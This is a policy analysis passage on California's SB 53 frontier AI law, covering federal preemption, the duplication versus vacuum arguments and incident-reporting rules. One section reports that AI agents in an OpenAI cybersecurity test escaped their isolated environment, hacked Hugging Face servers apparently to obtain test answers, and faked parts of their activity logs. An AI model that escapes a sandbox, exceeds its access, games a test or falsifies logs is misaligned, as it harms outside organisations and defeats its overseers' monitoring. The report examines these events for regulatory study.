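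The signing message also addressed the duplication objection. Newsom accepted that overseeing AI safety, especially where it involved national security, required working with the federal government. Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) quotes his promise that if the federal government adopted standards at least as protective as SB 53, California would have to align its rules so that businesses did not face "duplicative or conflicting requirements". He pointed to the federal designation clause as a start. Like the working group, he treated overlap as a problem to solve if it arose. He also presented the act as a way of "pressing the federal government to act".

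Other California politicians have continued to make the vacuum argument. When Newsom signed a bill on independent assessments of AI risk in September 2026, its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so" (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). He too was describing a general federal failure to act.

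### What the opponents said

In a joint letter in September, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet said they would oppose SB 53 unless Wiener amended it. A year earlier, the California Chamber's coalition had insisted that the federal government was acting. The excerpts of the new letter that the Assembly privacy committee printed do not contain that claim.

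The associations objected first to judging developers by their size. They argued that a small company could build a dangerous model, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and quoted the working group's warning against thresholds based on a company's characteristics. They had made the same objection to SB 1047, and Newsom had agreed. Their description of the bill was slightly unfair, because smaller companies that train frontier models still have basic reporting duties.

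Every three months, large developers would have to send Cal OES a summary of the risks from models they used internally, and the associations also feared that criminals or foreign governments would steal these summaries. SB 53 limits access to officials who need the information and exempts it from public records requests. It is still fair to ask whether an emergency services agency can protect such material, though the question would have been less pressing if the reports had gone to the Commerce Department.

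The letter's other complaints were mostly about fairness to companies. The associations thought a $1 million penalty was too much for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They wanted more flexibility when a company could not establish the facts of an incident within 15 days. They also wanted the bill to state that developers were not responsible for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified.

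Their argument about whistleblowers comes closest to the old duplication objection. They wrote that California's Labor Code and federal laws such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already protected employees who reported dangers. Sarbanes-Oxley is a weak example because it mainly covers fraud at publicly traded companies. The sponsors had also answered the general point in the spring, explaining that existing protections mostly depend on a violation of the law.

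The Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, opposed the bill outright in a letter that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses printed. It called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and many of the harms speculative, and predicted that developers would move their work out of California. It also criticized a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which the bill no longer used. It did not argue that federal agencies were already addressing these risks.

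The privacy committee cut passages from the three associations' letter, so the associations may have raised federal duplication in a part that it left out. OpenAI had come close to raising it in an open letter to Newsom in August. The company asked California to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had joined a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or had made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had signed such an agreement with the AI Safety Institute a year earlier.

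This request was more modest than OpenAI's in 2024, when it wanted the federal government alone to manage the most serious risks. But like the earlier duplication claim, it relied on treating a voluntary agreement as a substitute for a legal duty. SB 53 as enacted lets Cal OES accept equivalent federal rules only for incident reports, so OpenAI got much less than it had asked for.

The revocation may well have influenced opponents more than supporters. After January 2025 nobody could cite the Biden order as proof that federal rules were coming, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had made the duplication claim most plainly in 2024, is not on the committee's list of registered opponents. Still, most critics of SB 1047 had cited voluntary federal work, and they could have cited CAISI in the same way. They also had less to object to in SB 53, because it mostly requires disclosure, which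 leaves less room for federal and state duties to conflict.

### Why SB 53 became law

The simplest explanation for SB 53's success is that the bill was milder. The Hill notes that it had a better reception than its stricter predecessor. In September, legislators amended the bill to drop audits, reduce fines, remove contractors from the whistleblower protections, make companies' assessments of internal use confidential, and take away the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered. They also barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models, which gave developers some of the uniformity they had wanted from Congress.

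Nobody has fully explained who asked for these changes. The San Francisco Public Press article *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that, just after the bill passed, Wiener said he could not recall the details. His office later declined to name the people and organisations involved. The newspaper asked for legislative records and received only an archive of letters that had gone to other committees.

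Newsom's involvement matters nearly as much as the milder terms. In the press release on the signing, Wiener thanked him for convening the working group and for "working with us to refine the legislation", so Newsom was signing a bill his administration had helped shape. After the bill passed, Wiener's office had described it as enacting the working group's recommendations. A veto would have meant rejecting the advice of experts Newsom had appointed because of his previous veto. The Hill reports that he hinted at his support a week before he signed.

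Some influential parties had also changed sides, or at least stopped objecting. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Fei-Fei Li had lobbied against SB 1047, according to MultiState, and then helped lead a working group whose principles closely resembled the final version of SB 1047. Her support made it harder to describe SB 53 as written by people who did not understand the technology.

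These explanations fit the order of events in 2025 better than the revocation does. SB 53 had no registered opposition in April but attracted some after Wiener added transparency duties in July. The bill lost some of its force after the September amendments, for which even the three trade associations expressed appreciation. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses recorded the Assembly's vote on 12 September as 45 to 7. The Biden order was no longer in effect at any point in this period, so its absence cannot explain these shifts. The defeat of the moratorium was the only federal event that coincided with a change in the bill.

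Newsom would probably have signed the same bill in 2025 if the Biden order had still been in force, perhaps with a broader clause on accepting federal reports. The revocation could still help to explain why he vetoed a bill in 2024 and signed one in 2025, but he did not mention the order in his veto message. He asked for safety protocols based on evidence, which the working group and SB 53 then supplied.

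## Whether the vacuum argument is the stronger one

When Newsom said that SB 53 filled a gap, he was relying on four claims:

- Government needs to perform some function, such as collecting information about the most powerful AI models.
- No federal body performs it by compulsion, so companies can refuse to cooperate.
- A state is able to perform it.
- A state law does more good than harm while the gap lasts.

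A person can accept that the federal government has left a gap in AI regulation and still reject SB 53, because the bill may address a different problem or fill the gap poorly.

### The need for a government role

Few people in power now dispute that government should know something about these models before the public uses them. In SB 53's findings, the Legislature wrote that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. In a June 2026 order, Trump asked developers for early access to their models. CIO Dive, a trade publication, calls the order a "striking about-face" from his first-day revocation of Executive Order 14110 and attributes it to the debut of Mythos, an Anthropic model.

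An administration that wants to examine models before their release can't easily argue that government has no use for information about them. It can still argue that companies will provide the information voluntarily, so the dispute is over whether they should be required to.

### What was missing in Washington, and since when

Most of what SB 53's supporters said about the federal government in 2025 was already true in 2024. The Biden order was weak and revocable then, and Congress passed no frontier AI statute in either year. Wiener had made nearly the same argument for SB 1047.

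This is a good objection to the claim that Trump opened the gap in January 2025, but a poor one to filling the gap, which was just as real despite being older. It also makes Newsom look inconsistent, because he wrote in 2024 that inaction by Congress strengthened the case for a California law and vetoed the bill anyway. He could correctly answer that by 2025 he had better evidence and a milder bill.

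By 2026 the claim that no federal body compelled developers had to be narrowed to say that no federal agency routinely required every frontier developer to report. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. That was a stronger intervention than anything in section 4.2 of the Biden order or in SB 53, though it concerned only one company. The service also warns that voluntary reviews before release could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the government defines the covered models too narrowly, or if the reviews are too short to find the risks.

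### When inaction is a federal policy

The Trump administration chose its position, whereas the word "vacuum" suggests neglect. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a federal government so concerned about overregulation that it has opposed state laws on frontier AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) also reports a presidential order that discourages states from regulating AI. If federal officials have considered mandatory reporting and decided that it does more harm than good, California is disagreeing with their decision rather than filling a gap they left.

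A federal decision not to regulate usually leaves states free to regulate. The Supreme Court has recognised an exception where federal officials have authority over a subject and their inaction amounts to a ruling that nobody should regulate it. The court applies this exception narrowly. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Coast Guard had studied propeller guards for boat engines and decided not to require them. The court still let a man whose wife was killed by a propeller sue the manufacturer under state law, because the Coast Guard had not adopted a policy against guards.

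Trump's revocation of the Biden order is weaker evidence of such a ruling than the Coast Guard's decision, because the purposes he listed did not include AI. His order of 23 January 2025 is better evidence of a deliberate policy, but it instructs federal agencies and sets no rules for states.

California had legislated after a federal withdrawal before, in another law written by Wiener. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful websites and from charging sites for faster delivery, a policy known as net neutrality. During Trump's first term the FCC voted to repeal those rules and banned states from adopting their own. Wiener's SB 822 restored the main prohibitions within California and limited providers' ability to exempt favoured services from customers' data caps. Governor Jerry Brown signed it on 30 September 2018, and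 the US Justice Department sued the same day.

The FCC argued that light regulation was its policy for the whole country and that state rules would defeat that policy. In October 2019 a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal but struck down the blanket ban on state rules. The FCC had reclassified broadband in a way that gave up its power to impose net neutrality, and the court reasoned that an agency without power to regulate a subject cannot stop states from regulating it. In January 2022 a second appeals court refused to block SB 822, California's net neutrality law. It was still in force in January 2025, when a third court struck down the Biden FCC's attempt to restore the federal rules.

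This history shows that a state can legislate after a deliberate federal withdrawal, against federal opposition, and give companies steadier rules than an agency whose policy changes with the presidency. But it supports SB 53 less than it may seem, because SB 822 closely copied FCC rules that had bound internet providers for three years, while SB 53 reproduces little of the Biden order's reporting duty, which had produced a single survey. The court's reasoning also does not fully apply to SB 53, because the Commerce Department can still demand reports under the Defense Production Act.

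Congress could have made the administration's preference binding on the states, but in July 2025 the Senate removed the moratorium that would have done so. California was therefore free to disagree when Newsom signed SB 53. Supporters still had to defend the law on its merits, because the absence of a federal rule was partly deliberate.

### What a state can do without federal secrets or reach

OpenAI argued in 2024 that federal agencies were better placed than states to judge dangers to national security, and this is clearly true for some tasks. Trump's June 2026 order calls for a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. California officials have no general access to such measurements or to the government's secret knowledge of biological and nuclear weapons. They also have few practical ways to check on a data centre in another state.

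SB 53 mostly avoids these tasks. Developers carry out and describe their own risk assessments, so no state employee has to design a test for nerve agents. Federal officials and researchers abroad can also read a framework that a company publishes on its website, so California's borders matter less than they would for a rule about conduct.

The act accommodates federal work in other ways. It does not count lawful federal activity as a source of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. Cal OES and the Attorney General may also pass incident reports to the federal government. California can therefore collect information that Washington has stopped demanding and share some of it.

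Collecting reports is of limited use unless somebody understands them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says that SB 53 relies both on companies' expertise and on public bodies that can check their claims. It concludes that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Singer and his co-author Cuéllar also worked on the working group report, so they are assessing an approach they recommended, and their admission of its weaknesses is more persuasive than their praise.

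### How much of the federal duty SB 53 replaces

The table sets section 4.2, in the text that govinfo publishes, against the act that the California Legislature passed.

| Federal duty under section 4.2 | Nearest duty in SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tell Commerce about current and planned training of very large models | None. Developers publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model | Absent |
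| Report red-team results, including tests on biological weapons and software vulnerabilities | Large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new model, and send Cal OES summaries about internal use | Partly replaced |
| Report who owns and holds the model weights, and how they protect them | Large developers describe in their frameworks how they secure unreleased weights | Partly replaced |
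| Report the existence, location and computing power of large clusters | None | Absent |

SB 53 does not fully replace any of the four duties. Where it partly replaces one, the public gains information that the federal system would have kept confidential. But officials get less detail, because companies write summaries and may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A company must keep the unredacted version for five years but does not have to send it to anyone under the act. These duties also do not apply to developers with revenue of $500 million or less, whereas section 4.2 had no revenue threshold.

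The duties with no replacement are those that would have given officials advance notice of new models. An official who knows about a planned training run can ask about security before there is a model to steal. Under SB 53, the state may first learn about a model when the company deploys it. A large developer's quarterly summary could reveal the model earlier, but only if the developer has assessed the catastrophic risks of using it internally.

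SB 53 adds several things that section 4.2 did not contain:

- Developers must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, and members of the public can report them too.
- Large developers must follow their published frameworks. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and justify it.
- Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.
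- Certain employees can report dangers without retaliation, and large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for them.
- From January 2027, Cal OES and the Attorney General must produce annual summaries of the reports they have reviewed.

Nearly all of these additions would have been just as useful while the Biden order was in force. SB 53 therefore does more to address the older lack of public and enforceable information than to fill the gap the revocation left.

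### Whether a partial law is worth having

*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, defends the act because it does so little. Disclosure leaves companies free to experiment, and the reports should help lawmakers refine the rules once they know which risks are real. On this view, a stricter law would be worse because there are no agreed standards yet for dangerous behaviour by AI.

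Critics who want more regulation have the opposite complaint. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the act's treatment of safety as vague and its treatment of security as partial, and concludes that it provides only "disclosure of intentions". Its standard is verified compliance, so a disclosure law was bound to score badly, but the complaint is still sound. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the state has no systematic way to check whether a company is following its framework. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

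Some accounts overstate how much checking the act requires. Brookings states that developers' frameworks must include independent assessments, but the act only requires a large developer to describe how it approaches using third parties. Whistleblowers are also a limited source of information. The San Francisco Public Press found that the special protection for them excludes freelancers, temporary workers and thousands of junior staff.

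A weak law can do harm by reassuring people too much, which was one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047. There is a little evidence that SB 53 had this effect. In September 2026, when Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, asked about his veto of SB 1047, his spokesperson replied that he had since signed SB 53, a law "designed to be updated". But within weeks Newsom had ordered work on stronger rules, so any false reassurance was short-lived. None of these critics argues that the state would have been better off without the act. It appears to have done little harm in its first year, and the more serious doubt is whether it works.

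### The AI agent incidents of 2026

Disclosures in the summer of 2026 gave concrete grounds for that doubt. OpenAI disclosed that AI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, apparently to obtain the answers to the test. Hundreds of agents took part. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in which their systems had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations.

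At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for his agency later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The public learned the details from OpenAI and the outside investigators to whom it had given access. Neither Mission Local nor CalMatters mentions any report to Cal OES under the act.

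Snow's reading is easy to follow for most of the definition. Three of the four categories require actual harm, either an injury or catastrophic damage, and nobody had reported either.

The remaining category, deception of the developer, is harder to dismiss. The deception must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk. That exception is narrower than Mission Local's summary, which says the law covers incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI designed its test to measure skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. If the test was not also designed to check whether agents would deceive the company, the exception does not apply. Investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at monitoring.

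METR published that finding in late August, after Snow had testified. Cal OES may have had good reasons to keep its view, most likely that the episode did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But the question was closer than "did not meet the threshold" suggests, and a company that decides it has nothing to report does not have to explain its reasoning to the state.

Amendments made in September 2025 help explain the result. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Sen. Scott Wiener's office nevertheless gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report, without mentioning injury. People who relied on that description would have expected the state to hear about the Hugging Face attack.

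OpenAI might have mentioned the episode in one of the summaries that large developers send to Cal OES about the risks of using their models internally, but outsiders cannot tell because the summaries are confidential. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, complained at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The incident is strong evidence that voluntary disclosure is inadequate. Investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had noticed irregularities as early as May. They also agreed not to study how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his complaint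 that OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public but had told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested this allegation, and the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. If the complaint is right, the public knew of at most a third of the incidents.

SB 53 was supposed to prevent that kind of ignorance, so the same facts that support a compulsory duty also show that California's version was too narrow. The revoked federal duty might have done slightly better, because companies would have had to give Commerce the results of red-team tests on software vulnerabilities, and this test may have qualified. But section 4.2 had no separate duty to report incidents, and under BIS's proposed quarterly system, the results could have taken months to arrive.

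Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The vetoed text makes this plausible. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, and it did not require anyone to be hurt. The incident did have to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack qualified.

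California did act against OpenAI, using older and more general laws. Bonta sued the company in November for creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. Neither that article nor the one by IBTimes UK mentions a claim under SB 53. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory had found. A group of 15 states had also demanded information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. As the working group had predicted, general laws took the place of missing specific ones, but only after the damage was done.

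Support for a wider duty came quickly. In August OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). In September Newsom told state agencies to recommend how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He announced the results on 18 November in a press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). They include a deadline of 48 hours, instead of 15 days, for reporting critical incidents.

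### If events had gone differently

If the Biden order had survived and Commerce had completed its quarterly reporting rule, the duplication objection would have applied to SB 53 more than it ever did to SB 1047, because SB 53, like section 4.2 of the order, consists mostly of disclosure requirements. Large developers would have had to describe their test results and the security of their model weights twice. The federal designation clause would not have prevented this, because it covers only incident reports, which the order did not separately require. Supporters of SB 53 would have lost one argument, but most of the bill would still have added to the federal requirements, because the federal reports would have stayed confidential and the bill's incident reports, enforceable frameworks and whistleblower protections would have had no federal equivalent.

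If Congress had written the same reporting duties into a statute, Trump could not have ended them with a signature, and relying on Washington would have been much safer. But to survive a change of policy, the statute would have had to place the duty directly on developers. The Defense Production Act still allows Commerce to demand this information, but Commerce has chosen not to. Even if the duty had fallen directly on developers, a hostile administration could have declined to enforce it. The vacuum argument would have been limited to what the statute left out, such as public disclosure.

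The most revealing case is one in which Newsom had signed SB 1047 before Trump revoked the order. California's safety protocols and incident reports would have continued, and annual audits would have begun in 2026. Many of the requirements that opponents called duplicative would then have been the only ones in force. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, told Mission Local that the state could have begun setting up mandatory audits and required companies to take measures against losses of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have advanced state policy by about two years.

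Both opinions come from people who regret the veto, and neither proves that an audit would have stopped the agents. An auditor who visits once a year could easily miss a flaw in one test environment. SB 1047 might also have provoked a more determined effort in Congress to displace it. Still, this case shows that a second layer of regulation has some value when a president can remove the first, whereas the duplication objection treated that layer only as a burden.

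### Comparing the two arguments

The vacuum argument was the more accurate of the two when people made it. Most of SB 1047's duties had no federal counterpart in 2024, but supporters of SB 53 were right in 2025 that no federal agency routinely required frontier developers to report and that Congress had passed no comprehensive law. They were wrong only if they implied that the federal government was doing nothing, because CAISI was still testing models by agreement.

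Both arguments depend on federal decisions that California does not control. A revocation can immediately undermine the argument that a state law duplicates federal rules, and a new federal reporting rule could do the same to the argument that there is a vacuum. If California relies on a federal programme that then disappears, nobody collects the information. If it passes a law and a federal duty follows, companies file some reports twice until the state adjusts its rules. Judging by BIS's estimate for its own reporting system, this duplication would cost companies of this size little. The case for state action would be weaker if the law banned or delayed models, because a mistake could then do far more harm than extra paperwork.

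Neither argument proves as much as its proponents wanted. Complete duplication would have been a good reason not to legislate, but the partial overlap in 2024 was only a reason to accept federal forms in place of state ones. A federal gap is a reason for a state to consider acting, but it doesn't settle what the state should do. Umberg used the revocation to call for rules on particular uses of AI. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, began from the lack of meaningful action in Congress and wanted companies to be liable for the harm their products cause, a liability SB 53 does not impose.

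Newsom has used the argument for very different policies. In 2025 he cited the federal gap when he signed a disclosure law. In November 2026 he again described California as filling a federal vacuum, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, but this time his proposals included licensed auditors and a state power to shut down dangerous systems. SB 1047 had included audit and shutdown requirements, and Congress had been just as inactive when he vetoed it.

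## What happens to SB 53 if federal rules return

Newsom justified SB 53 partly by the lack of federal rules, so the act needs a way to accommodate them if they are adopted. It does this mainly through the federal designation clause, which he mentioned when he signed the act. There has been little occasion to use the clause so far. Since September 2025 the Trump administration has put more effort into removing state AI laws than into replacing them, although a bill in the House of Representatives would create federal duties stricter in some respects than California's.

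### How the federal designation clause works

SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, allows but does not require Cal OES to adopt regulations designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. To qualify, the federal document must set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not need to require reports to California.

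A designation affects a developer only after the developer declares to Cal OES that it intends to rely on the federal document. The developer then complies with the state's incident-reporting section by meeting the federal standard, and violates SB 53 if it fails to meet that standard. This lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation. Cal OES must revoke a designation when the federal document stops meeting the two conditions, but the act sets no deadline for doing so.

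Including guidance documents is unusual. Federal guidance is normally voluntary, but a company that chose to rely on a designated document would have to follow it under California law. The state could therefore enforce a standard that the federal government only recommended. It could also penalise a large developer for breaking a federal rule that federal officials had decided not to enforce.

The clause also offers some protection against a repeat of January 2025, when Executive Order 14110 was revoked. If a president repealed a designated rule, Cal OES would have to revoke the designation, and the state's reporting duty would apply again without a new state law.

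This arrangement would leave California with less information. If developers reported only to the federal government, Cal OES might not learn about incidents at companies in the state, because the act does not make sharing reports a condition of designation. The public would also learn less, since the agency's annual summaries cover only the incidents it has reviewed.

### An example with a 72-hour deadline

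If the Commerce Department required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, its rule would be stricter than California's ordinary 15-day deadline but looser than the 24 hours SB 53 allows when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The act does not specify whether Cal OES should compare the two systems as a whole or deadline by deadline, so the agency could reasonably wait until Commerce added an emergency rule. It would also have to check that the federal rule covered the same kinds of incidents, including a model's deception of its developer.

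Suppose Cal OES designates the rule, and a large developer relying on it discovers an incident on 1 March. The company must report to Commerce by 4 March and does not have to file with Cal OES. If it reports on 10 March, it has broken the federal rule and therefore SB 53, even though California's own deadline would have been 16 March. It could owe the state up to $1 million on top of any federal penalty.

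A cautious company might choose not to use the clause. It would have to meet the federal deadline anyway, and using the clause would save it one form but expose it to a second penalty for the same mistake.

California could also disrupt the arrangement by tightening its own law. If the Legislature adopted the 48-hour deadline that Newsom proposed in November 2026, a 72-hour federal rule would no longer be stricter than the state's, and Cal OES would have to decide whether a rule allowing one extra day was "substantially equivalent".

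### Federal definitions and local rules

The Department of Technology must consider federal thresholds when it recommends changes to SB 53's definitions. If a federal law or regulation contains a suitable definition, the department must align its recommendation with that definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Only the Legislature can act on them, so a new federal definition would not automatically change who must comply with SB 53.

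Aligning SB 53 with federal rules would not always narrow it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a large frontier developer as one that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. SB 53 counts only revenue, with a threshold of $500 million a year. A start-up that had spent billions on training but sold little would avoid California's heavier duties while meeting the House bill's definition.

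SB 53 also overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. California was overriding local rules even though it did not want Washington to override state ones. Unlike the moratorium's supporters, however, the state put its own duties in place at the same time.

### A partial answer to the duplication objection

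SB 53 handles overlap with federal rules better than SB 1047 did, but only for incident reports. Its other duties apply in addition to those under other laws, as SB 1047's would have. If Congress required safety frameworks, large developers would need one under federal law and another under SB 53.

Developers could probably write a single document to satisfy both SB 53 and the federal rules. SB 53 lets a developer include its transparency report in a larger publication, such as the system card that many companies issue with a new model, and nothing in the act prevents a company from using one framework for both. The extra work would come from differences between the laws, for example if they defined catastrophic risk differently.

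The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in 2025 that the designation clause "may lay the framework for a national standard" for incident reporting. That was optimistic, because Cal OES cannot accept a federal standard until one exists. The agency has probably not designated anything, since the federal measures of 2025 and 2026 gave it no obvious standard to choose.

### The executive order of December 2025

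In November 2025 Trump urged House Republicans to ban state AI regulation through the annual defence bill or a separate one, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Congress did not put the ban in the defence bill, and on 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, which calls for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), a law firm's briefing for companies, and Jungwirth and Ceja Cardenas (2025), in *Federal Executive Order on State Artificial Intelligence Lawmaking*, written for California's counties, describe its main instructions:

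- The Attorney General had to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had to identify "onerous" state laws, refer them to the task force and make the states responsible ineligible for certain federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
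- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make developers alter a model's "truthful outputs".
- White House advisers had to draft a preemption bill for Congress, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

None of these instructions changes a state law. The Constitution makes valid federal law superior to state law, but an executive order tells federal agencies how to use the powers they already have. It cannot give them powers that Congress has withheld. To displace SB 53, Trump would need a court to find it unlawful, an agency with authority from Congress to override it, or a new federal statute.

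Gibson Dunn's lawyers thought it unlikely that any existing federal regime could preempt the main state AI laws, and they doubted that the courts would strike those laws down. The government could argue that the laws burden interstate commerce too heavily, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from pork producers in 2023. The FCC mostly regulates telecommunications, and it cannot preempt state law in a field it has no power to regulate. That principle had helped California keep its net neutrality law. An FTC policy statement does not have the force of law. The broadband money came to around $20 billion for all the states together, which the firm considered too little to sway California.

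The firm told businesses to keep complying with state laws. Jungwirth and Ceja Cardenas likewise wrote that the order "does not alter any enacted legislation", but they warned that the federal government might challenge California's AI laws and singled out SB 53. The act provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, and that if a court strikes down one of its duties, the rest survive.

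### Newsom's and Wiener's replies

Newsom responded the same day in a press release from his office, *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation*. He accused Trump and David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, of "running a con", and much of the release is about California's share of AI companies, jobs and investment. One sentence makes the vacuum argument that Trump and congressional Republicans had not passed even basic consumer protections for AI, so giving them sole control "in practice would mean no AI safeguards". This is a better argument than the accusation of corruption because it doesn't depend on Trump's motives. Newsom's office also listed laws on frontier models and catastrophic harms among those under threat, which it had not done when it attacked the moratorium in June.

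Wiener replied at a conference in Washington in February 2026. Broadband Breakfast quotes him as calling it "absurd" for the federal government to take no action on AI while telling the states to take none either. He was running for Congress at the time and had good reason to criticise the president. But he also said that SB 53 would make a good national standard. If Congress adopted it, supporters of a single standard could hardly complain about a patchwork of state laws, so any objection would have to be to the duties SB 53 imposes.

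The White House's treatment of Utah that month suggests that it objected partly to the duties themselves. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator there, had proposed a bill that used the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53, placed its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, and allowed the same 15 days to report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the administration wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed". The bill then died in the Senate. Unlike SB 53, it also required child protection plans for popular chatbots, but its thresholds and reporting deadline were so close to California's that they would have added little to any patchwork of state laws.

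### Lawsuits and the FTC's proposed statement

The Justice Department and xAI both went to court over Colorado's AI Act, which the December order had criticised by name. Colorado's governor signed a milder replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The suits may have sped up the replacement, but the governor had expressed reservations about the original act when he signed it, and legislators had already delayed it once.

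The same article, from 29 November 2026, reviews a year of federal efforts against state AI laws and does not mention a federal lawsuit against SB 53. That does not prove there was none, but SB 53 is among the best-known state AI laws, and it would have been odd to leave out a challenge to it. The article also does not mention an FCC disclosure standard, though that was the only instruction in the December order that could have given developers a federal duty to replace California's.

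The FTC voted 2 to 0 in July to seek comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly preempts a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, answered that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the commission is right, its theory hardly applies to SB 53, which requires companies to describe how they handle catastrophic risks but not to change what their models tell users.

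### From a federal ceiling to a federal floor

Congress could override California's law without any of these legal difficulties, and the White House asked it to do something close to that on 20 March 2026. Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports that the administration's framework for legislation says states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", though they could still enforce general laws that prohibit fraud or protect children and consumers. The framework's principles for Congress covered children's safety, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education. A law that followed them would have displaced SB 53 without requiring anyone to report on catastrophic risk.

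PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports that Republican leaders had by then failed twice to attach preemption to unrelated legislation and hoped to add it to a package of children's online safety bills. Congress had still not enacted a preemption statute by the end of November.

On 4 June, Representative Jay Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the first serious attempt to combine preemption with federal duties, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, pass an independent audit every six months and pay up to $1 million a day for each violation. States would have lost the power to regulate how companies build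 AI models. The transparency and audit duties and the freeze on state laws would all have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

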